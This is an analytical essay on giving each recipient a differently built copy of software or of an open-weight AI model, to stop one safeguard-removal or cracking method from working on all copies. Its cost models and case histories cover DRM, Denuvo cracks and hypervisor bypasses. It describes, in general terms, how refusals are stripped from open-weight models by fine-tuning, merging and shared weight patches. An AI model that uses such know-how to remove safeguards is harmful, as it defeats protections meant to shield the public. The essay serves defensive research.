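# Individualized copies of software and of open-weight models as a defence against reusable attacks

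## Per-copy individualization and the case for applying it to open-weight models

In per-copy individualization, a software vendor gives every customer a copy of the program that does the same job but has different internal code, in the hope that an attack developed on one copy will fail on the others. Companies have used the technique mostly against piracy, for instance in programs that play copy-protected music.

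The same idea might apply to open-weight models, AI models that developers let others download, run and modify. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but people have found ways to remove the refusals. Everyone who downloads a model normally gets the same file, so a removal method that works for one person works for all. Giving each recipient a different variant could in principle prevent one method from working on every copy.

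### The trouble with identical copies

Software companies ship identical copies because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. An attacker who has broken one copy can reuse the attack on any other, a weakness that Anckaert, Jakubowski and Venkatesan (2006), in *Proteus*, attribute to this way of distributing software. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) likewise say that most software attacks rely on the target behaving predictably, and that mass distribution of identical programs makes mass exploitation easy. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's used the term "Break-Once, Run Everywhere" for cases where broken content ends up on a website for anyone to download. More broadly, a break-once-run-everywhere attack is any attack developed on one copy that then works on all copies with little extra effort.

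Anckaert and colleagues doubted that any defence would hold for long against a motivated attacker, so they proposed limiting the reach of a successful attack, both in space (other people's copies) and in time (later versions of the program). Limiting it in space requires diversification, the automatic production of versions that do the same job but differ internally. Individualization is diversification in which each recipient gets a different version. Jacob, Jakubowski and colleagues write in *The Superdiversifier* that a break on one system may not work on others, which would ideally force crackers to repeat the same effort for every copy.

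The attacker in this setting owns the machine and can inspect, run and alter the program at leisure. ASPIRE, a research project on software protection, calls this a man-at-the-end attack. Operating systems hamper outside attacks by shuffling a program's memory layout when they load it, but Anckaert and colleagues note that someone with physical access could easily turn off most protections of this sort. Differences meant to hinder the owner must therefore be in the distributed copy itself and be hard to remove.

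### Weights, safeguards and ways of changing them

The owner of an open-weight model is in the same position, but holds mostly numbers rather than code. A language model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple processing units pass numbers to one another. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between these units. Training means showing the network a very large number of examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. Even a model small enough for a laptop can have several billion weights. The code that runs them is fairly generic, so whoever has the weights effectively has the model.

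For an open-weight model, the safeguards of interest are properties that the developer has trained into the weights. The model may refuse certain requests, or it may lack certain knowledge because the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data or tried to remove the knowledge afterwards. "Safeguard" can also refer to filters that screen a user's requests and the model's answers, but people who run a model on their own computer can leave these out, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out.

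Users routinely change a model's weights for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of new examples to make it better at something specific, such as legal drafting or a minority language. It shifts the existing weights, usually by small amounts, and needs far less data and computing power than the original training.

An adapter is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources. The user leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, which the software combines with those weights when the model runs. The adapter can be a tiny fraction of the model's size, so people can store and send it separately, but it does nothing without a model.

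Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for many laptops, but somewhat reduces its quality.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same structure into a single model. In the simplest case, the user averages the weights position by position. Merging lets people combine the strengths of several fine-tuned models without further training.

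Tampering often uses these same operations. It means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request) to remove a safeguard. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, merging, quantization and pruning weights among the changes that can impair a model's safety. They add that even where a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

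### What one attacker can pass on to another

Someone who has removed a model's safeguards can share the result in three different forms, and individualization bears differently on each.

A tampering recipe is a procedure that takes any suitable model as input and removes its safeguards. Its counterpart in software is a cracking technique, such as a general way of finding and disabling licence checks. Anyone who receives a recipe still has to run it on their own copy, which takes some computing power and possibly some skill, though automation can reduce the skill to very little. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, removing refusals required knowledge of model internals until a tool released in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command. To stop a recipe, individualization would have to disrupt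 whatever the recipe relies on finding in a model, and do so differently in each copy.

A weight patch is a saved change to weights, such as a difference file or an adapter, that someone makes on one copy and others apply to theirs. Software crackers exchange patch files in a similar way. A simple patch file replaces specific bytes at set locations in a program, and it works only if the recipient's program has the expected code there. A weight patch changes the weight at a given position by a given amount, which is useful only if that weight has the same role in both copies. If a developer had arranged the weights differently in the recipient's variant, the patch would change the wrong ones. This makes patches the most natural target for individualization.

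The tampered model corresponds to a cracked program. It is a finished set of weights that recipients can download and run, regardless of which variant they had before or whether they had one at all. On Hugging Face, where much of this exchange takes place, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, together with 547 merges and 8,164 compressed repackagings, mostly quantized versions that run on consumer hardware. (These are counts of repositories, so some may contain the same weights.) Pirated music and software travelled by similar routes. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues describe a loose collection of networks that ranged from peer-to-peer file sharing to copied CDs and emailed passwords.

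### The argument in five premises

The argument for individualizing open-weight models is that a break developed on one copy would no longer work for everybody. The argument holds only if all five of the following premises are true.

1. Each recipient gets a different copy. A developer who now uploads one file would have to produce a separate variant for each recipient, and the recipients would have to keep to their own. If one of them posts an untouched variant on a public site and ten thousand people download it, those ten thousand again hold identical copies.

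2. The differences lie where tampering acts, so that work done on one copy fails on another. A different file name or a changed label in the header would make two files distinct without hindering anyone. Anckaert and colleagues set the corresponding goal for software, that an attack on one version should be hard to retarget at another. For models the premise has to hold against recipes as well as patches, and a variant might stop a patch while leaving a recipe unaffected.

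3. Holders of one or several copies cannot cheaply undo the differences. Someone with a single variant might convert it to a standard form on which shared patches work. People with several variants might compare them and see what the developer varied, which is a form of collusion. The danger is most obvious when the developer relies on function-preserving changes, which rearrange the weights but leave every output the same. Weight matching is the attempt to find the rearrangement that brings two such copies back into line.

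4. Finished tampered models are not passed around, or tracing deters people from doing so. Tracing would rely on a fingerprint, a mark in each copy that identifies its recipient, and on the developer knowing who the recipients are. Software vendors have a further option here. In an earlier piracy-prevention scheme that Anckaert and colleagues summarize, the vendor issues updates tailored to individual copies, as a protection against the case where somebody distributes a complete cracked version. Open-weight developers have no comparable hold over a copy once it is out. They cannot recall it, and as Bengio and colleagues observe, they cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Hence the weight that the premise puts on tracing.

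5. Making and delivering the copies is affordable. For ordinary software, Larsen and colleagues credited the internet with making it possible to distribute individualized programs, and cloud computing with supplying the power to generate them. A model is a much larger file than most programs, and the developer may want to test each variant before sending it out. The numbers can be large too. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. At one variant per download, even ten cents a variant would come to $300,000 a month, and the developer would pay it for honest users as well as for those who tamper.

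The first three premises together imply that recipes and patches do not carry over from one copy to another. Only the fourth premise applies to tampered models, because a tampered model does not depend on the recipient's copy.

### A simple cost model

A simple calculation shows how much attackers' total cost depends on the form in which they share their work. ASPIRE divides the economics of an attack into an identification phase, in which the attacker engineers the break, and an exploitation phase, in which the attacker uses it. The same division applies to models. Let F be the cost of first working out a break, r the cost of replaying it on another copy, d the cost of downloading a finished result, and N the number of people who want a model without its safeguards.

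With identical copies, F counts once and r counts once for each user, so the total is F + N·r. If individualization works as intended and each user must break their own copy, the total is N·F. If one user breaks one copy and the others download the result, the total is F + N·d.

Suppose F is $20,000, r is $20, d is $1 and N is 10,000. The value of r is based on the "tens of dollars" figure from Casper and colleagues, and the other three values are illustrative.

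| Situation | Formula | Total cost to attackers | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, each user replays the break | F + N·r | $220,000 | $22 |
| Individualized copies, each user starts afresh | N·F | $200 million | $20,000 |
| Individualized copies, one finished result shared | F + N·d | $30,000 | $3 |

The cost rises about nine hundredfold from the first row to the second, and this increase is the whole appeal of individualization. Few people who would spend $22 on an unrestricted model would spend $20,000. Anckaert and colleagues expected a similar effect in software, where attackers might have less incentive to attack at all if each attack reached fewer copies.

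The third row is lower than the first because downloading costs less than replaying. The third row's formula doesn't depend on whether the copies differ, so users of identical copies can share a finished result at the same price. Tracing might raise the cost, but the penalty would fall on the person who uploads the tampered model, and the people who download it would still pay about a dollar each.

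N·F also assumes the extreme case, in which an attacker learns nothing from breaking one copy that helps with the next. More generally, adapting a known break to a different copy has some cost a, and the total is F + (N − 1)·a + N·r. If a is zero, the total is the same as for identical copies, and individualization has gained the developer nothing. If a is $200, the total is about $2.2 million, or $222 per user, which is ten times the cost with identical copies but only about a ninetieth of the cost of a fresh break. The cost per user approaches $20,000 only if a stays close to F, which requires the differences between copies to be in the parts that tampering acts on and to be expensive for holders of the copies to remove.

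In the model, individualization also does not hinder an attacker who wants one tampered copy for private use. That attacker has to find only one break, and pays roughly F whether or not other people's copies are different. Anckaert and colleagues make a similar exception for software, since someone who only wants to learn how a feature works needs to inspect just one copy. Individualization is meant to stop users who have neither the skill nor the money to find a break themselves and depend on someone else's.

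## How software copies are made to differ

The effort needed to adapt a known break to another copy depends on what the vendor's tools change between copies. Moving a licence check to another address, for example, stops a simple patch file but not an attacker who can find the check by watching the program run.

### From program evolution to individual copies

Cohen's *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution* (1993) attributed the success of many attacks to defences that stay the same while attacks keep changing. As a remedy, Cohen proposed program evolution, the automated creation of equivalent programs. In 1997, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley argued that computer scientists had overlooked the benefits of diversity. According to *N-Version Obfuscation* (Xu, Zhou and Lyu, 2015), Forrest's group suggested adding code that has no function, restructuring existing code and varying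 the memory layout. Both proposals addressed attacks from outside.

Work on using diversity against crackers came later. In 2004, Anckaert, De Sutter and De Bosschere proposed it as a way to prevent piracy, and *Proteus* followed in 2006. In *Run-Time Randomization to Mitigate Tampering* (2007), Anckaert, Jakubowski and colleagues still found surprisingly little public research on using diversity to protect a program from its own user.

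Their paper describes the general design of a diversifier, D, which takes a piece of code c and a number i and produces a version D(c, i) that behaves the same as c but consists of different code. Ideally, every number gives a different version. The vendor should assume that attackers know how the diversifier works and have one or more of the versions it produced. The vendor only needs to keep the number for a customer's copy to recreate it later.

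### What the tools change

Instruction substitution replaces a few machine instructions with others that have the same effect. To swap the contents of two registers (small storage slots inside the processor), a program can copy the first to a spare register, the second to the first, and the spare to the second. Jacob and colleagues' tool, the superdiversifier, searched for alternatives by trying sequences of up to five instructions of four types. Of 8,308,224 sequences, 2,426 swapped the registers. A secret key can determine which sequences the tool tries, and so which version a customer gets.

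To check that a replacement is equivalent to the original, the tool first runs each candidate on random inputs, which eliminates most of them quickly, and then uses a logic solver on the rest. Random tests alone are not enough because they can miss rare errors. In one case, a thousand of them failed to expose two instructions in the wrong order, which changed the result for only two of about 4.3 billion possible inputs. The search grows so fast with the length of the code that the tool could only handle about five or six instructions at a time.

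Reordering changes where a program's code and data are located. *ΔBreakpad* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2017) combines three simple methods: shuffling the program's functions, inserting instructions that do nothing, and leaving random gaps in the memory area where functions keep their temporary data. Even a single transformation can produce a huge number of versions. In one benchmark program, Anckaert and colleagues could choose independently at 83,759 places whether to apply one, which gives about 10^25,214 versions. They warn against treating such numbers as a measure of strength. A tool that decides before each of n instructions whether to insert one that does nothing can produce 2^n versions, but attackers can easily get around most defences of this kind.

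To give each copy its own virtual machine, the vendor translates part of the program into the instructions of an invented processor and includes an interpreter that carries them out. The instructions differ between copies, so the number 17 might mean "add" in one and "compare" in another. A cracker can look up a real processor's instructions in the manufacturer's documentation but has to work out the invented ones from the interpreter. Anckaert and colleagues found in *Proteus* that this approach slowed programs considerably, and they advised against it where speed matters. Abrath, Coppens and colleagues report in *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* that commercial protection tools such as Themida and VMProtect also translate code into invented instruction sets.

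Run-time variation lets the vendor ship identical copies that take different paths when they run. In the simplest case, a tool duplicates a piece of code, rewrites both duplicates and adds a switch that chooses between them more or less at random. The choice can depend on the system clock, on the timing of parallel tasks or on the program's own data.

Anckaert and colleagues designed this method around how crackers work, which they describe as a cycle of locating the unwanted behaviour, altering it and testing the result. If the program takes a different path each time, the behaviour is harder to locate and testing is less reliable. For example, a vendor could use one licence check in 90% of cases and another in the rest, so that a cracker who has disabled only the first believes the job is finished. If the choice depends on the computer's hardware, the cracked program may work for the cracker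 and fail for other people. A cracker can respond by recording every input to a run and replaying it exactly, which takes a lot of memory, or by forcing the program to make the same choice every time.

In the evaluation, the tool applied the transformations that duplicate or split code at about 5% of the possible places. Programs became about a quarter larger and 7% slower on average. The evaluation covered the number of possible versions and the resources needed to produce them, but nobody tried to crack the resulting programs.

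### Differences of location and differences of logic

Suppose a program asks for a licence key. A routine checks the key, and a branch instruction then either starts the program or displays "Invalid licence". In copy A, the branch is at byte 5,120. A cracker makes a patch file that overwrites the branch so that the program always starts.

In copy B, the vendor's tool has shuffled the functions, so the branch is at byte 7,344 and byte 5,120 holds code that draws a window. The patch damages that code and the program crashes, but the licence check remains intact.

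The cracker might next use a tool that searches for the bytes around the branch instead of going to a fixed address. Jacob and colleagues mention tools that scan games and copy-protection software for particular byte patterns and replace them. The vendor can counter such tools with instruction substitution, so that the byte pattern from copy A does not occur in copy B.

However, the cracker can look for the check by what it does. The cracker runs copy B with a wrong key, records which instructions it carries out, and works back from the error message to the branch that led there. The method works on both copies because both display the message after a wrong key. If the cracker automates the search and shares the tool, breaking a third copy takes almost no extra work.

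Copies A and B differ in location. Both make the same decision, but in different places and perhaps with different instructions, so the attacker has to find it again in each copy. Copies can also differ in logic, meaning how the program reaches the decision or whether it makes one at all. Copy C, for example, might have no branch to overwrite. It could instead use the licence key to decrypt data that the program needs later, so that a wrong key produces nonsense.

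| How the cracker finds the check | Check moved | Check moved and rewritten | Check works differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its address | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| By its bytes | Works | Fails | Fails |
| By what it does | Works | Works | Needs a new analysis |

Most diversification makes copies differ in where their parts are located, because it is meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) acknowledge that diversity therefore has no effect on attacks that exploit faulty program logic, however the vendor implements that logic.

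In computer games, for example, a cheater who wants to see through walls needs to find where the game stores a wall's transparency. A tool called Cheat Engine can record a chain of steps that leads to the value, such as "go to the entry at position 24 of this structure, then to position 4 of the next". Abrath and colleagues point out that these steps still work after the vendor has rearranged the code and the operating system has shuffled the memory. To stop them from working, the vendor has to reorder the entries within the structures and update all the code that uses them to match.

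### Attacks from outside and attacks by the owner

Some of the best results for diversification are in protecting users against intruders. Many intrusions work by stringing together tiny fragments of code already in the victim's program, so the intruder has to know where each fragment is. Larsen and colleagues report that diversification removed up to 99.95% of the original fragments. Attacks that two published tools had generated for the original program failed on the diversified versions. Making fewer changes to the code that runs most often reduced the slowdown caused by diversification from 5% to about 1%.

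These results depend on the intruder not knowing what the victim's copy looks like. Even a small leak can defeat a simple scheme. Ordinary memory shuffling, for example, moves all addresses in a segment by the same amount, so an intruder who learns one address can work out the others. An owner has the entire copy from the start and can retry a failed attack with little more than a restart.

Larsen and colleagues expect all users might accept diversification that protects them from intruders, but not all would apply it to prevent piracy or tampering. The researchers would therefore run the diversifier in the app store, where users cannot turn it off, and send each customer a finished variant.

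Like an intruder, a cracker who makes patches for strangers doesn't have their copies. But the strangers want the attack to succeed, and can run a search tool on their own copies or send one to the cracker, which no victim of an intrusion would do. The 99.95% figure shows how little an intruder can assume about an unseen copy, but it doesn't apply to people who can examine the copy.

### Copies that give different results

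Xu and colleagues make the copies differ in what they compute. Their method, N-version obfuscation, has a similar name to N-version programming, an older technique for making software more reliable. In N-version programming, separate teams write equivalent programs to the same specification, and the programs run in parallel and vote on the result (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014, *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*). N-version obfuscation gives each user a single version that is deliberately not equivalent to anyone else's.

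The method requires a program that communicates with a server. Each user's copy contains its own variant of SHA-1, a standard procedure that turns a message into a short check value. SHA-1 works in 80 rounds, and the standard prescribes a formula and a constant for each. Xu and colleagues' tool instead picks the formulas and constants at random for each copy, so two copies compute different check values for the same message. A copy attaches a check value to every request, and the server uses its record of that copy's formulas and constants to verify the value.

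The vendor also interleaves this code with a routine that detects tampering. A cracker can disable the routine on their own machine, but if they pass the altered code to someone else, that person's requests will have the wrong check values and the server can refuse them.

Xu and colleagues estimated the attacker's effort with a formula and did not test it with real attackers. The effort to break n copies is c₀ + n(c₁ + c₂), where c₀ is the effort for the first break, c₁ the effort to obtain the protected code from another machine, and c₂ the effort to tamper with it. An attacker could instead compare two copies to see which settings vary, then build a general version of the procedure that works with any copy's settings. The attacker then has to extract the settings from each copy, and the effort for this, c₃, replaces c₂.

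Xu and colleagues conclude that the effort grows in proportion to the number of copies in both cases. The effort of replaying a break on identical copies grows in the same way, so the protection depends on how large c₂ and c₃ are. If a script can extract the settings in a minute, breaking the thousandth copy takes little effort. They say that their method does not itself make reverse engineering harder, so the size of c₂ and c₃ depends on other techniques for hiding the code. The method also requires that the program need something a server can refuse, because a program that works offline would not need a correct check value.

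### Changing the code over time

The ASPIRE framework, which Abrath and colleagues describe, likewise needs a server, and only suits programs that are always online. The vendor's tools remove selected pieces of the program's code before distribution. The program downloads each piece when it needs it and stores it at a random place in memory. The server can later order the program to discard the piece and fetch a different version. If the program doesn't confirm the change, the vendor has reason to suspect tampering and can stop delivering content.

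A video service could use this to replace the decoder after a certain number of frames and send the next frames in a form that the old decoder cannot read. Vendors could also change their licence checks periodically. A vendor who has planned future checks can issue keys that will pass all of them, while keys made by a cracker who has analysed only the current check may stop working after the next change. Both uses alter the program's logic, so it would not be enough for an attacker to find the old code in a new place.

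The slowdown varies widely. The compression program bzip2 took 279 seconds on a test task without protection. It took 14% longer when Abrath and colleagues renewed some of its functions, which made up about 20% of its running time, every five seconds. When they renewed every function each second, it took 132% longer, though they did not intend this as a realistic setting. They also tried the framework on a video protection library from Nagravision and a licence manager from SafeNet. They noticed only slight delays there, but did not time them.

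There is less evidence on security. Professional testers attacked the two companies' software for several months, but only in versions without renewal, which the researchers were still developing. The researchers later checked whether renewal would have countered specific steps the testers had taken. They report that it would have, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details. They also argue that renewal slows attackers down. This is plausible, since attackers often refine a script over many runs of the same code, but no outside tester confirmed it in the published evaluation.

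### Attacks that compare copies

An attacker with two copies of a program can compare them using diffing tools, which automatically match up corresponding parts and list what differs. Comparing the versions before and after a security update can reveal the flaw that the update repairs, which attackers can then exploit on machines without the update. In *Protecting your software updates*, Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere tested how far the most frequently cited diffing tools can automate the search for such flaws.

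If a diffing tool can match the licence check in one individualized copy to the one in another, the attacker knows where to apply an existing patch. Comparing the copies may also reveal what the vendor varies, such as the SHA-1 settings in N-version obfuscation.

Better tools, such as BinDiff, compare the program's control-flow graph as well as its bytes. This graph maps which blocks of code can lead to which others, and it lets BinDiff match blocks even after small changes to their contents. Jacob and colleagues therefore recommend changing both the blocks and the graph. In one example, their tool turned a block of eight instructions into equivalent blocks of 14 and 21 instructions. To change the graph, a vendor can move pieces of code into new functions and add jumps that never take place.

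No known method can quickly find the original graph inside the enlarged one in every case. Jacob and colleagues noted that this difficulty protects a real program only if its particular graph is hard to find and the added parts do not stand out. They also thought an attacker would be unlikely to succeed in using a tool like theirs to convert all copies to a standard form if the copies had several layers of overlapping changes, but they did not test this.

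Abrath and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, some of the transformations in ASPIRE prevented diffing tools from matching code automatically. They conjecture that attackers would therefore struggle to automate the matching of renewed code. Comparing variants of an AI model involves different methods, because the attacker matches numbers instead of instructions.

### Costs for the vendor

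Larsen and colleagues cut the time needed to produce a new variant of the Firefox 17 browser from 1 hour 41 minutes to 25 minutes by reusing work that is the same for all variants. At that rate, one machine would need about 48 years to produce a million variants, so the vendor would have to use many machines. Larsen and colleagues suggest keeping a stock of finished variants and, if demand is too high, giving the same one to two customers. This hardly helps an intruder who doesn't know which customers have the same variant, but two customers with the same variant could find each other if they wanted to share a patch.

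Diversification also makes testing harder. Vendors normally test one version thoroughly and then release it. With a million variants, they could test only a sample and would have to trust that the diversifier produced the rest correctly.

Individualized copies are harder to update, because a patch for one variant may not fit another. The vendor can send every customer a complete new copy, which is expensive on mobile connections, or recreate each customer's variant and produce an update for it. Recreating a variant requires the random number that generated it. Larsen and colleagues advise storing half of this number in the program and half on a server, because an intruder who obtained all of it could reconstruct the victim's copy.

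When a program crashes, it often sends the vendor a report containing memory addresses, which the vendor's server translates into lines of source code. This translation fails if every copy has different addresses. According to Abrath and colleagues, developers of large open-source projects consider it infeasible to store a translation file for every variant because the files are too big. Rebuilding a variant after each crash would take too much computing power. In ΔBreakpad, the crash report includes the random numbers used to create the variant and a small correction file, from which the server reconstructs the translation. In tests on standard benchmark programs, ΔBreakpad added little computation, storage or data transfer.

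ΔBreakpad is meant for software that is diversified to defend against intruders. Its crash reports work because the program contains the information needed to reconstruct its own differences. A vendor who used the same design against piracy would give the attacker that information.

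## What individualized DRM clients and software copies achieved against crackers

Vendors tied software to individual customers long before researchers proposed diversification. Often every customer received the same code, and only something the program checked, such as a serial number, key or licence, was unique. Technology that controls how customers use software, music or films is called digital rights management (DRM).

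### Programs tied to one machine

Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, writes that software firms began to enforce their licences once enough computers were in use for customers to share programs. Programs often checked the processor's serial number. In 1981, Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control program displayed a fault message every few months. The message contained the customer's licence number in encrypted form, and the customer had to phone the company for a password to keep the system running. Anyone who understood the mechanism could have defeated it, but Anderson says it worked well because the caller was usually a junior clerk.

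Early microcomputers had no processor serial numbers, so vendors had to find or create something unique. Some sold a dongle, a small device that the customer plugged into the computer and the program checked for. Others marked part of the hard disk as faulty and hid essential code there, where ordinary copying tools would miss it. A product that Anderson worked on in 1989 recorded the computer's memory, extension cards and printer, and asked the user to phone a helpline if these changed too much.

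One attack worked against most of these methods. The cracker went through the program with a debugger, a tool for running code step by step, and removed every call to the copy protection. After that, it made no difference which machine the copy had belonged to. Hobbyists competed to put unprotected versions online as soon as possible after launch. Even paying customers used them, because they were easier to back up and often more reliable. In terms of the earlier cost model, one hobbyist did the work of the first break, and everyone else only had to download the result.

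Vendors could prevent this by keeping essential code out of the customer's reach. The most elaborate dongles ran part of the program themselves, and a licence server on a company's network could do the same for many machines. These measures cost money, and Anderson reports that vendors generally stopped trying to protect mass-market programs by technical means. They kept licence servers for expensive products such as engineering software, whose buyers often also depended on technical support.

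### Unique keys and revocation

DRM for music and films gives each user a unique key. In the basic scheme, which companies used from the 1990s in products such as Windows Media Player, the publisher encrypts a file and supplies a licence separately. The licence contains the file's key, encrypted with the user's unique key. One user's licence is therefore useless to another, even if both have the same encrypted file.

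The weakness is that both customers' players end up with the same song. Anderson notes that the scheme depends on the player obeying the licence. If someone gets the decrypted song or the file's key out of the player, anyone can use it.

Unique keys also let the publisher revoke a key that has leaked. If a thousand film players each have their own key, a disc could carry the film's key in a thousand encrypted forms, one for each player, though real systems can use more compact arrangements. If pirates publish the key of player 417, the publisher leaves that player's form off future discs. The leaked key won't open those discs, and the other 999 players continue to work. However, the leaked key still opens every disc sold before the change, and revocation has no effect on films the pirates have already decrypted.

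Revocation in the Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected DVDs, was too coarse. According to *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003), a study by the security company Cryptography Research, the film industry was supposed to be able to revoke a manufacturer's key so that new DVDs would not play on that manufacturer's players. That would have affected everyone who had bought one of those players. Kocher and colleagues thought consumers would not have tolerated this for a major manufacturer, so CSS would probably have failed even with good encryption.

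The CSS encryption on DVDs was trivial to break, and attackers bypassed revocation entirely. CSS also could not revoke an individual player or trace a pirated film to the player it came from. By the time of the study, DVD-copying software was widely available, and the industry could not repair CSS without making every existing player obsolete.

Manufacturers also had little reason to protect the system. Some made players that let owners switch off the regional restrictions by pressing a secret sequence of buttons, and profited from the extra sales. Cryptography Research stopped auditing CSS products because vendors only wanted evidence that theirs were not the least secure on the market.

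### Security code on each disc

Kocher and colleagues proposed putting the security code on the disc instead of in the player. The player would contain a simple virtual machine, and each film would come with its own program for that machine. The program would check details such as the player's software version and the connected screen, then determine whether and how to decode the film. If attackers found a weakness, the publisher could add a countermeasure to the next film's program without replacing anyone's player. BD+, a protection system for Blu-ray discs, later used this approach.

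The code differs between films, but every copy of a film has the same code. An attack on one film can therefore work on all its copies, while the next film may require a new attack.

To revoke a player, the publisher also needs to know which one the pirates used. A published key would identify the player, but pirates can keep the key secret and publish only the decrypted film. Kocher and colleagues therefore wanted the code on the disc to hide a forensic mark in the picture during playback that would identify the equipment used to decode the film. They thought pirates could remove conventional watermarks after analysing a device that detects them, but that forensic marks could be extremely robust.

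They did not expect to eliminate piracy, because no player could stop people from recording a screen or sharing files online. They compared themselves to credit card companies, which had kept fraud below 0.1% by managing their risk, even though magnetic stripes are insecure. But they did claim that every attack on a system like theirs would have an effective response. This claim was a prediction about a design, and their company held patents on the approach and offered to license it.

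### How Denuvo differs between games and machines

Denuvo, a protection system for PC games, has had to respond to repeated attacks for more than a decade. Its maker is an Austrian company of the same name, owned by the security firm Irdeto. The system first appeared in 2014 with the football game *FIFA 15*, according to Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end*.

Denuvo differs between customers' machines and between games. Irdeto's *Video Game Anti-Piracy*, a product page, describes the check on each machine. The system confirms with the online shop that the customer owns the game, then issues a token, a small piece of data bound to the customer's hardware. The game runs only on a machine that matches the token, so it will not start if the customer copies both to a friend's computer.

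Irdeto says it has issued more than 3.4 billion licences. A token is small and a server can produce it on demand, so it is much easier to individualize than an entire program or AI model.

Denuvo also merges protection code into each game, and newer games usually have a newer version of that code. Crackers therefore had to analyse each game separately, which could take months, as TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) explains. But once they had removed the checks, the game no longer needed a token and ran on anyone's computer.

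Details of Denuvo's protection code are hard to confirm because Denuvo does not publish them, and The Escapist found that accounts by people who claim to have analysed the code contradict one another. A crack of *Assassin's Creed: Mirage* from September 2026 gives some idea of the code's extent. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* reports that a group called RUNE removed 200 of Denuvo's virtual machine components and 34 functions that VMProtect had translated. The game's main file shrank from 496 to 102 megabytes. On one powerful PC, the average frame rate rose by 15% and the lowest by 76%, which suggests that the protection had considerably slowed the game for paying customers.

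### How long the protection lasted

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* (2026) traces how the time needed to crack Denuvo rose and fell:

| Period | Result |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Crackers need about a month |
| 2016 version | Holds for about a year and a half |
| 2017 | Cracks on release day become normal again |
| From about 2018 | With VMProtect added, a game takes weeks or months |
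| 2019 | Crackers achieve a full crack |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games remain uncracked |
| Early 2026 | A new kind of bypass appears within hours of some releases |

The game *Mass Effect: Andromeda* shows how an update could limit a crack to older copies. In 2017, a group called CPY cracked version 1.04 within ten days of release. The developer then issued version 1.05 with a newer version of Denuvo. According to Techdirt's *Denuvo Strikes Back*, the crack did not work on the update, and pirates had to keep playing the older version. Two other games with the newer protection, *For Honor* and *Sniper Elite 4*, had gone almost two months without a crack. The update did not stop people from downloading and playing cracked copies of version 1.04.

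The long quiet period after 2019 is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that apparently only two crackers worked on Denuvo in these years, first Empress and then voices38. Denuvo was hard to break, but few people had the skill, patience and free time to work on it unpaid. The record does not show how long it would have lasted against more attackers.

### Tools that carry over to other games

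The differences between games protect them only while crackers have to start afresh on each one. The cracker voices38 seems to have automated part of the work. *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, reports that voices38 announced in March 2026 that tools for the 2024 version of Denuvo were ready and that the 2025 version would be next. This suggests that the tools are specific to a version of Denuvo and can be used on several games that share it.

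The pace of releases fits this explanation. In September 2026, voices38 published five cracks at once after a 21-day break. *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* (Sobiraj, 2026) attributes this to increasingly effective tools. By mid-September, Denuvo had a list of 26 games that it accused voices38 of cracking. Some were several years old, such as *FIFA 20*, and others were recent.

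The evidence for automation is indirect, because voices38 has not published the tools or said how long each game takes. Five releases on one day could each have taken weeks of work. Some new games still went uncracked for a while. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* reports that voices38 cracked that game in late 2026, less than a month after its release. In the cost model, the cost *a* of adapting a known break to another game appears to have fallen, but not to zero.

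Tools of this kind are the closest precedent in games for a tampering recipe, though voices38's still needed an expert to use them.

### A bypass beneath the operating system

Another method avoids most of the work of analysing a game. It uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and can control the information that software above it receives about the computer. When Denuvo's code requests information from the processor, the hypervisor intercepts the request and returns a false answer, so the game runs as if it were a legitimate copy. Tom's Hardware distinguishes this bypass from a crack, which changes the game's own code to remove or disable the protection.

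A group called MKDev demonstrated the method on *Persona 5 Royal* in December 2025 and published an explanation of it. Others then applied it to more games. A bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* came out about an hour after the game's release, and one for *Crimson Desert* came out on the day of release. TorrentFreak reports that these bypasses also defeat other DRM software.

The bypass largely avoids both of the differences Denuvo introduces, between games and between machines. The arrangement of a game's protection code matters less because the attacker leaves that code in place. Binding a token to one machine also achieves little if a hypervisor can make a different machine return the expected values.

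By spring 2026, pirates had a crack or bypass for every known PC game with Denuvo except some virtual-reality titles, according to Maruccia. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* limits the claim to single-player games. Maruccia relied on a list kept by an online piracy community, which shows that a crack or bypass existed for each game but not how well it worked.

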